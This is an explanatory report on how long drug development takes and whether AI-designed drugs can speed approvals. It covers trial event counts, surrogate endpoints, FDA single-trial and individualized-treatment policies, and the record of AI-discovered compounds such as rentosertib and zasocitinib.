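A few places let patients get unapproved treatments without joining a trial. Under a 2025 law in Montana, licensed clinics may offer drugs that have passed only Phase 1, including to people who are not terminally ill. Florida lets doctors use some unapproved stem cell treatments for joint problems, wounds and pain. Federal law still restricts shipping unapproved drugs between states, so these laws open a much smaller market than their wording alone would allow.

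In Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras, a company has sold an experimental gene therapy for about $25,000. The Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law authorizing such zones was unconstitutional. The medical zone at Boao in southern China has stricter rules. Hospitals there can use products that foreign regulators have approved but China has not, and companies can use the resulting data to apply for approval in China.

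Such places can give individuals earlier access to treatments, and doctors there may notice a large effect or a serious side effect. But these places are unlikely to speed up approvals much, because people who pay for a treatment are rarely willing to risk getting a placebo. A clinic therefore usually has no comparison group and cannot tell whether its patients would have improved anyway.

### Which trials move abroad

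First trials are the easiest to move to another country because they need few participants and often no patients. China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the United States' share in 2021, according to HHS. Chinese sponsors and hospitals registered more than 2,900 trials of new drugs in 2025, up 18% from 2024, and the number of cell and gene therapy trials grew by about 30%, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026).

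Much of this growth comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs, so it does not show how many trials left the United States. Xinhua puts the value of foreign licensing deals for Chinese drugs in 2026 at more than $120 billion by mid-September, but only a little over $10 billion of that was upfront payments. The rest usually depends on whether the drugs succeed.

A company that runs its first trial abroad still needs an IND to run the next one in the United States. If starting abroad saves a full year, a 15.5-year program takes 14.5 years, about 6% less. The company may gain more from postponing American requirements, because it never has to do the remaining work if the drug fails in Phase 1. It can then test more candidates with the same money, which matters if AI produces many more of them.

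The FDA has accepted early results from abroad for decades. The Cancer Letter's *FDA IND Approval Of New Cancer Drug Is First* (1986) reported the first cancer drug to get an IND on the basis of Phase 1 trials in Europe. The agency accepts a foreign study done without an IND if the researchers followed good clinical practice, including ethics review, and FDA inspectors can check the data. These conditions limit how far countries can compete for trials by lowering standards, at least for companies that want to sell in the United States.

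For the FDA to approve a drug on foreign data alone, the results must also apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022, the agency rejected the lung cancer drug sintilimab, which its sponsors had tested in a trial run entirely in China. The trial compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients were already getting similar immune drugs. In 2023, the agency approved toripalimab for a cancer of the upper throat on the basis of Asian trials. That cancer is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China, which made Asian trials easier to justify.

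Some companies start abroad and then run the decisive trial in the United States. Chinese doctors first tested the blood cancer treatment cilta-cel in an investigator-initiated trial. The early results helped attract a large American partner, but did not replace an American trial. The FDA approved cilta-cel in 2022 after a trial in which 97 American patients received it.

The US government may now make foreign development more expensive. Negotiations over the fees that companies pay the FDA have included rewards for domestic development and possibly higher charges for applications without American trial data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Higher charges could persuade companies to include more American patients, but hospitals would still take as long to approve the trial and sign the contract.

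## How much evidence approval requires and how long it takes to collect

Many confirmatory trials cannot end until enough participants have died, broken a bone or had some other event that the drug is supposed to prevent. The better a drug works, the fewer events researchers need, so a trial of a very effective drug can finish in about a year when the same trial of a weak drug would take almost four. But a large effect does not make late side effects appear sooner, and even an excellent drug needs a long trial if the events are rare. Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting earlier or weaker evidence, but they will then approve more drugs that don't help.

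### How many events a trial needs

Suppose researchers randomly give half the patients a new drug and half a placebo, then count deaths. The hazard is the rate at which the patients still alive are dying. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard with the drug divided by the hazard without it. A drug that cuts the death rate by 20% has an HR of 0.8, and one that doesn't change it has an HR of 1.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power), a trial with two equal groups needs about this many deaths in total:

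D = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The statistician David Schoenfeld published the formula in 1983, and Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives it. The trial estimates ln HR with a standard error (a measure of how far chance may have moved the estimate) of about 2/√D. By convention, the result is statistically significant if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that, the true value has to lie 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 from zero. Setting ln HR (ignoring its sign) equal to 2.8 × 2/√D and solving for D gives the formula.

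| Reduction in the event rate | HR | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | about 2,830 |
| 20% | 0.8 | about 630 |
| 40% | 0.6 | about 120 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 38 |

The formula doesn't include the number of patients or the length of the trial. Researchers can get 630 deaths from 6,300 patients if a tenth of them die, or from 1,260 if half die.

Biology determines how quickly events happen in a trial, but the number of events needed depends partly on an evidence requirement that regulators could relax. If they accepted a 10% chance that a useless drug passes its trial, instead of the usual 2.5%, the trial would need 43% fewer events. Ethics rules matter mainly when they forbid a placebo, because comparing a drug with an existing treatment requires more events.

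### Drugs with large effects

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He also blames bureaucracy, but expects that a drug with a large effect could get through the whole process in about a year.

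The event formula largely supports this. The table below shows how long a trial takes if 100 patients join every month until it ends and half of them get the drug.

| Event rate without the drug | Drug cuts the rate by 20% | Drug cuts the rate by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| 1% a year | 11 years | 3 years |

The trial of the stronger drug needs only about a seventeenth as many events but still takes more than a quarter as long, because events come slowly at first, when few patients have joined. A sponsor could shorten a trial by running it at more hospitals, and in the slowest case would have to, since the trial would otherwise enroll about 13,000 people over 11 years.

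Drugs with very large effects have gone from first patient to approval quickly, though not within a year. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite the leukemia drug imatinib, whose benefit is visible in national death rates. The FDA approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, and relied on blood counts instead of waiting for survival results.

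Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections, took longer. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* lists it among medicine's recent successes. Almost four years passed between the start of its first large prevention trial in 2021 and US approval in June 2025, even though none of the 2,134 women who received it in that trial became infected. Only about 2% of comparable women caught HIV each year, so the trial had to be large, and it enrolled more than 5,000. Ethics rules also made a placebo unacceptable, because pills that prevent HIV already existed. The Covid-19 vaccines, Amodei's own example, could be tested faster because infections were common during the pandemic.

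### Rare and late harms

A trial that needs few patients to show a benefit may be too small to show that a drug is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains a simple rule. If none of n people has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule uses 3 because the chance of seeing no cases is 5% when three are expected. To rule out a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 people, researchers therefore need about 3,000 people to have taken the drug without experiencing it.

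In the one-year trial in the table, about 1,150 patients would join and about 575 would get the drug. If none of those 575 had liver failure, the drug could still cause it in as many as 1 in 190 patients. The average patient would have taken the drug for less than six months. This much safety evidence may be enough for a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but it is hardly enough for a pill that healthy people take to prevent heart disease.

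Regulators already ask for more evidence than a trial of a very effective drug would supply. Under an international guideline for drugs intended for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. By the rule of three, 1,500 people are enough to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 500. But a late side effect that affects 3 in 100 people might not appear in any of the 100 followed for a year.

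Enrolling more patients doesn't help a trial detect harm that takes years to appear. The leukemia in the French gene therapy trials developed two and a half to six years after treatment. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial of about 2,600 people found that those taking it had nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on placebo. The difference became apparent only after 18 months of use.

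Regulators set how rare a harm the sponsor must rule out, but they can't change how long a harm takes to develop. They can approve the drug first and watch for late harms afterwards, as they do with most drugs today. Patients then benefit sooner, but people who never agreed to take part in a trial will be the first to discover any late harm.

### Why a promising drug can still need a long trial

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) replies to a later interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Its author, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, objects that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are different variables. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that share to 90%, sponsors would waste far less money on failures, but they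 would still have to recruit patients and follow them until the results were in.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet she counts only two drugs in late-stage development. She blames the trials, which typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

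Under the event formula, a trial needs about 120 hip fractures to show a 40% reduction in them. In the main trial of the osteoporosis drug denosumab, 1.2% of women on placebo broke a hip within three years. At that rate, a three-year trial would need about 12,500 women. The denosumab trial enrolled only 7,868 because its main outcome was spine fractures. These were six times as common as hip fractures in the placebo group, and the drug reduced them by 68%.

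A company would find it hard to repeat that trial today, because effective drugs now exist and women at high risk should not get a placebo. Osteoporosis trials are already long and large because fractures are infrequent and the trials must count them. The ethics rule against giving high-risk women a placebo makes the trials even larger. Cheap generic drugs probably also discourage investors, so trial length may not be the only reason few new drugs are in development.

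Teslo also cites an economic study of cancer research by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015). Blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts short-term endpoints, attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumors. The researchers estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Long trials therefore affect which diseases companies work on. Even if AI produced good drug candidates for every disease, companies would have a reason to develop the cancer drugs before those for aging.

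Her distinction answers the interview well but the essay only partly. In the essay, Amodei's argument concerns the size of a drug's effect, and a larger effect does shorten a trial. Greater confidence that a drug will work shortens a trial only if the regulator accepts it in place of some of the evidence. An AI system that only picked out more drugs with a 20% benefit would raise the success rate, but each trial would still need around 630 events.

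Teslo is also skeptical that AI will predict trial results with near-certainty without far more data from people. Most drug-discovery models are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. Building better ones requires early trials in patients, which also take time.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement used in place of a slow outcome. Researchers in an osteoporosis trial can measure every participant's bone density, but few participants break a bone, so a trial that compares bone density can enroll hundreds of people instead of thousands.

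Before researchers can use a measurement in place of a health outcome, they have to show that it predicts the outcome. Doctors learned this from a trial published in 1990, in which sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years, but the new bone was weak. Women who took the drug did not have significantly fewer spinal fractures than women on placebo, and they had about three times as many fractures elsewhere. Around the same time, a heart trial called CAST tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors had taken to be a warning sign of sudden death. In that trial, 8.3% of patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo.

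The effort to get the FDA to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay to obstacles outside the science: companies held the trial data separately, few funders wanted to pay for something every competitor could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. If Teslo is right, much of the 12 years was procedural delay that AI could not have removed by analyzing the data faster.

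But researchers could test bone density as a stand-in for fractures only because companies had already run many long fracture trials. One pooled analysis used data on more than 90,000 participants. No such trials exist for a disease that no drug has yet slowed. AI could suggest a promising blood test for aging in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to show that changing the result makes people live longer. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers of aging may be what longevity research needs most.

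Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the sponsor must later confirm the benefit. Brown and colleagues found that it was associated with development times about three years shorter. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate. Sponsors had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

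Some confirmatory trials were unfinished or too small, so a missing confirmation does not prove that a drug is useless. But patients can spend years on a drug that doesn't work. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial had found no benefit by 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, and lets it withdraw a drug more quickly if the sponsor doesn't finish the trial.

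Accelerated approval does not shorten the time a drug's clinical benefit takes to appear, but it lets patients take the drug in the meantime. That is good for patients if the drug later proves effective, as imatinib did, but bad for them if it fails its confirmatory trial, as Makena did.

### Adaptive, platform and real-time trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers set rules in advance for changing the trial as results come in. They may drop a dose that isn't working, or stop early if the benefit is clear. They have to set a higher standard of proof for these early checks. If they checked the results ten times and stopped as soon as a difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug with no effect helps or harms patients would rise from 5% to about 19%.

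Ethical concerns can shorten a trial, because it is hard to justify keeping patients on a placebo once a drug has clearly proved better. But a trial that stops early leaves less evidence on side effects.

Sponsors can also combine Phase 2 and Phase 3 into one trial that starts by comparing doses and then continues with the best one. This avoids the pause between the phases, and sponsors don't have to set up the trial at each hospital again. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* predicts that this design will become the best choice for many drugs.

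A platform trial tests several drugs for one disease under a shared plan, and adds or drops drugs as it goes. Testing four drugs in separate trials takes eight groups of patients, four on the drugs and four as controls. A platform trial with one shared control group needs five, or about 38% fewer patients if the groups are the same size. Hogan Lovells' *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development* (2026) describes the FDA's draft guidance of June 2026, which also covers basket trials. These test one drug in several groups of patients with different diseases or forms of a disease.

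Since patients are scarce, platform trials could raise the number of drugs that hospitals can test each year, but they save less time for an individual drug. The British prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE had been running since 2005 when researchers added the drug abiraterone in November 2011. They enrolled 1,917 men for that comparison in a little over two years, but the results came out only in 2017, after enough men had died to show that the drug prolonged life.

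The FDA's real-time trial pilot is meant to shorten the pauses between trials and after the last one. Sponsors normally collect, check and analyze all the data before they send it to the agency. In a real-time trial, FDA reviewers follow the results as they accumulate, so they could respond sooner when the sponsor wants to start the next phase. If real-time review halved both the 20 months of gaps between trials and the one-year final review, a drug would arrive 16 months earlier. That is probably optimistic, because only part of the gaps is spent waiting on the FDA. Real-time review also wouldn't shorten the trials themselves, because researchers would still have to wait just as long to see which patients have strokes or recover.

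### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence for approval. Confirmatory evidence can come from research on how the drug works, from related diseases or from similar drugs.

Prasad and Makary themselves give the statistical case for requiring two trials. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that this difference matters less today because companies rarely test substances they know little about, and because a second trial does not correct for a bad control group or a dubious endpoint.

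The protection a second trial gives patients depends on how many of the drugs entering Phase 3 work. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drugs if each trial had 80% power and regulators considered only the trial results.

| Share of drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 400 | about 13 |
| 50% | Two | 320 | under 1 |
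| 10% | One | 80 | about 23 |
| 10% | Two | 64 | under 1 |

If half the drugs work, a one-trial rule lets through 13 useless drugs and gains 80 effective ones. If only a tenth work, more than a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. The case for a single trial therefore gets stronger if AI improves the drugs that reach Phase 3, and weaker if AI only produces more of them. In either case, good confirmatory evidence would screen out some of the useless drugs.

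A single trial also provides less information on safety. If each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people, two trials together can rule out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, while one can rule out only a harm that affects 1 in 500.

A second pivotal trial adds two to four years and costs $50 million to $500 million, according to Gibson Dunn. But sponsors often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one may save little time. The law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and more than half of the new drugs approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to an analysis cited in Glance's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026). According to AJMC, the FDA's new single-trial default matters most for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already.

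The FDA may still ask for a second trial if the first relies on a surrogate or short-term outcome, or if it is unclear how the drug works. Under the revised draft guidance of June 2026, a sponsor should get the agency's agreement to a single trial by the end of Phase 2.

Companies also have to consider whether the policy will last. The FDA announced it in a journal article and can reverse it without a formal procedure. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former agency officials criticized how the policy was developed. By December 2026 the agency had an acting commissioner, and some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expected it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. A drug that enters Phase 2 now may finish Phase 3 under officials with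 different views.

### Approval from very few patients

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a mutation that left his liver unable to dispose of ammonia, a poison that builds up when the body breaks down protein. About half of babies with the severe form of this disorder die in early infancy. Within about six months, doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, tested it in mice and monkeys, and had it made. The FDA took a week to allow its use in this one patient. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025.

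Musunuru and colleagues (2025) reported that after treatment the patient could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines. The result was encouraging, but a single patient can't show how much of the improvement came from the treatment. The doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they don't know what share of the cells they corrected. Most of the six months went into design, manufacturing and safety tests, and very little went into ethics and regulatory review.

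Researchers can learn a lot from a few patients if they know what happens without treatment. Suppose only 1 in 100 untreated patients ever improves. If three treated patients all improve, the chance that all three would have improved without treatment is one in a million. In a depression trial, three recoveries would be almost no evidence that the drug worked, because many people recover from depression without one.

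In February 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on its plausible-mechanism framework for individualized treatments, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The framework is meant for genetic conditions with a known biological cause. Instead of a large randomized trial, sponsors can support their case for approval with evidence that the treatment reached its target and that biological markers and patients' health changed as expected.

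A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (October 2026), deals with patients who have different mutations in the same gene. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that one license could cover several versions of a gene-editing treatment. The developer would define in advance which parts may change, such as the molecule that guides the editor to the mutation. It could then add a version within those limits without a new trial, if the existing evidence supports it. It would still have to test each version for unintended edits, and treatments for unrelated genes would need their own applications. The draft's recommendations are not binding, and the comment period closed on November 27.

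For these diseases, the FDA would be removing an evidence requirement that nobody could meet, since a mutation found in five children doesn't provide enough patients for a trial. But safety data may be limited when such a treatment is approved (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). If ten patients have no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Parents may reasonably accept that uncertainty for a baby who would probably die otherwise. The developer can follow the children for years afterwards, but it cannot know at approval what an edited gene does over a lifetime.

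In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that every major evidence requirement should identify the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. For a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons may resolve almost all the uncertainty, so a new trial in patients would add little. Few common diseases have a single known cause that a drug can correct. For an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tested in people, the main uncertainty is whether acting on the target slows the disease at all. Researchers can find that out only by giving the drug to patients and watching them for as long as the disease takes to get worse.

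## Whether AI-designed drugs fail less often

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI supplied drugs that fail less often, it could increase the number of new medicines even if trials took just as long. AI-discovered drugs have so far passed Phase 1 unusually often. In Phase 2, where researchers get the first signs of whether a drug works, they seem to pass about as often as other drugs, but only a few have finished that phase.

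### How success rates multiply

A drug has to pass every phase, so its chance of approval is the product of the separate success rates. Suppose 50% of drugs pass Phase 1, 40% of those pass Phase 2, 58% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of the applications:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.90 ≈ 0.10

About 10 of every 100 drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. If AI raised only the Phase 1 success rate, to 85%, about 18 would be approved. Each drug would take as long as before, but the number of approvals would rise by about 70%.

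Current success rates are probably lower. PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, puts the industry's Phase 1 success rate at 40% to 65% and its Phase 2 rate at 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The table uses the middle of the Phase 1 range for current rates and keeps the rates after Phase 2 at 58% and 90% throughout.

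| Case | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Approvals per 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Round figures, better Phase 1 | 85% | 40% | 18 |
| Current rates | 52% | 29% | 8 |
| Current rates, better Phase 1 | 85% | 29% | 13 |

An improvement in Phase 2 success saves more money than a proportionally equal improvement in Phase 1. Santoro (2026), in an article on investment in AI drug discovery, puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1, $13 million in Phase 2 and $20 million or far more in Phase 3. With the round figures and one trial per phase, companies spend about $139 million on trials for each approved drug. Raising Phase 1 success from 50% to 85% only lowers that to $123 million, because for every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, companies then have to run 85 Phase 2 trials instead of 50. Raising Phase 2 success from 40% to 68% instead gives the same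 18 approvals per 100 drugs, at $97 million each.

### The record so far

The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their broad definition of "AI-discovered" covered small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines found with AI, compounds aimed at a target AI had identified, and existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. Of 24 compounds with Phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (87.5%), as did 4 of 10 with Phase 2 results (40%).

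With so few drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2. Chance alone therefore doesn't easily explain the Phase 1 result, but the Phase 2 result is consistent with AI-discovered drugs doing much better or much worse than others. Researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 140 drugs to reliably distinguish a 40% success rate from the industry's 29%.

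The kinds of drugs in the sample may explain part of the high Phase 1 rate. Existing drugs being tested for new uses have usually already passed safety tests in people. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI-derived programs work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely. A conventional company working on the same targets might have done equally well. The sample also wasn't random, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out. In 2023, 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials, and the first drugs to produce results may not be typical of the rest.

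Passing Phase 1 doesn't guarantee that a drug advances to Phase 2. The developers of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed compound, dropped it after Phase 1 despite a favorable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

Roland reports a fairer 2026 comparison of AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed Phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. Phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups. The IQVIA Institute counted only programs whose use of AI it had verified, so the sample is again small. If success rates in the later phases stayed at current levels, a 75% success rate in Phase 1 would raise approvals from 8 to 11 per 100 drugs.

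Both counts would make sense if AI helps more with designing molecules than with working out what causes disease. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI models can learn how molecules behave from plentiful data and known physical rules, but nobody has comparable data on what causes most diseases. PitchBook suggests that AI companies' high Phase 1 success rate may come from choosing better targets. But a better target should help mostly in Phase 2, and ten results are too few to tell whether it has.

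AI-designed drugs have failed in both phases. Santoro notes that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its lead program in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not hold up. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug failed. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics simulations and machine learning, halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

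### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is a daily pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to rank possible targets from tissue data, biological networks and the scientific literature. The company chose TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive scarring and that few researchers had studied for this disease. A second AI system generated molecules to block it. Going from target discovery to a candidate for safety testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers followed.

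In an early Phase 2 trial, researchers at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusually good results could account for much of the difference. Patients also continued their standard treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

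The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose on September 9, 2026, so even the first patient won't finish treatment until September 2027. Rentosertib is the more informative test of AI because its success would suggest that software can find a useful target as well as a usable molecule.

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much further along. The biotech company Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger's software, which helped chemists predict how tightly each molecule would bind, and the Japanese drug company Takeda later bought the drug. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and hardly affects closely related enzymes. AI did not discover the target, because Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients with its drug deucravacitinib, on the market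 since 2022.

In two randomized Phase 3 trials run by Takeda, zasocitinib beat both placebo and apremilast, an older pill, on every main measure. RTTNews reports that in the trial with 1,108 participants, about 30% had completely clear skin by week 16. A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, another older drug. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, skin was completely clear in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's greater selectivity and longer-lasting effect.

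But patients on zasocitinib had more adverse events than the comparison groups. By Takeda's figures, 62.1% had at least one in the first 16 weeks, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. Serious events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

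Zasocitinib shows that computational design can produce a clearly better molecule for a known target. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends partly on the definition, since its designers relied heavily on physics simulations. If it counts, an AI-designed drug has already succeeded in Phase 3. Otherwise, evidence of such a success will have to wait for drugs such as rentosertib.

### More candidates or better predictions

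Faster and cheaper tools have not made drug development more efficient in the past. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) note that the number of drug-like molecules chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

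Their explanation centers on predictive validity, or how closely a test's ranking of drug candidates matches how those candidates would rank in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. In their simplest model, a company tests many candidates, keeps those that score above a threshold, and finds out how many work in patients. Testing more candidates lets the company set a higher threshold.

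The table uses this model to show what share of the selected candidates would work if 1% of all candidates would.

| Correlation with results in patients | Company keeps the top 1 in 1,000 | Company keeps the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

At a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share that work from 14% to 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases that share to 23% without testing more candidates. At a correlation of 0.1, a tenfold increase in testing has almost no effect. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined, and pointed out that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice.

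Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A second test that mostly agrees with the first but is a poor predictor of how patients respond can even lower the share of selected candidates that work. An AI model trained on a company's cell experiments may have this flaw, even if it accurately predicts the results of new cell experiments.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that average predictive validity has fallen because good disease models lead to good treatments, and research then moves on to diseases with worse models. That is plausible but hard to test, because measuring validity precisely would require giving patients many drug candidates that had failed in the laboratory. Even a good model isn't enough if the trials are too long and expensive, as with osteoporosis.

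AI software that only designs ten times as many molecules moves a company from the table's middle column to the right-hand one, while software that predicts results in patients moves it down the rows. AI companies have made some progress on prediction in chemistry. Insilico Medicine says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per program and picks a candidate in 12 to 18 months, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. But those predictions are about the molecule, and a well-designed molecule still fails if its target doesn't matter to the disease.

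### When candidates outnumber places in trials

When places in trials are limited, extra candidates help only as far as companies can pick out the best ones. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year, of which 50 reach Phase 2 and 20 pass it. If AI doubles the number entering to 200 and raises Phase 1 success to 85%, but patients, hospitals and money still allow only 50 Phase 2 trials, then 170 drugs compete for those 50 places.

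If companies choose drugs at random, 20 pass Phase 2, as before, and approvals stay at about 10. If they rank the drugs by a prediction that has a correlation of 0.1 with results in patients, about 22 pass. With a correlation of 0.3, about 27 pass, but testing them takes 27 Phase 3 trials instead of 20. If companies can't run more Phase 3 trials, approvals will rise only if a larger share of the drugs in Phase 3 succeed.

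Recent figures don't clearly show whether companies are running out of trial places. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025, down 11%. More funding doesn't automatically lead to more trials. The Consulting Report's *IQVIA Report Reveals Key Improvements in Biopharma R&D Metrics* says that funding for drug companies had reached a ten-year high of $102 billion, while the number of trials had only returned to its pre-pandemic level.

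But the system has handled more trials before. Companies started about 4,100 trials in 2014, 6,250 in 2021 and 5,318 in 2024 (ITIF, 2024). Hospitals could probably take on some of the extra work if sponsors paid for it, unless trials have become much more demanding.

Trials may run out of patients with a particular disease sooner. Ten Phase 3 trials the size of rentosertib's would need 3,200 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and a patient usually can't join two drug trials at once.

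## What Covid-19 showed about faster trials

On January 10, 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine against it 343 days later, after a placebo-controlled trial in more than 30,000 consenting volunteers. The fastest earlier vaccine had taken four years, according to *The vaccine got to us incredibly fast* (Your Local Epidemiologist). Development can therefore go much faster than usual with consent, ethics review and large trials still in place. But some of the speed came from years of earlier research and the virus's rapid spread, and few other diseases have both.

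### From sequence to authorization

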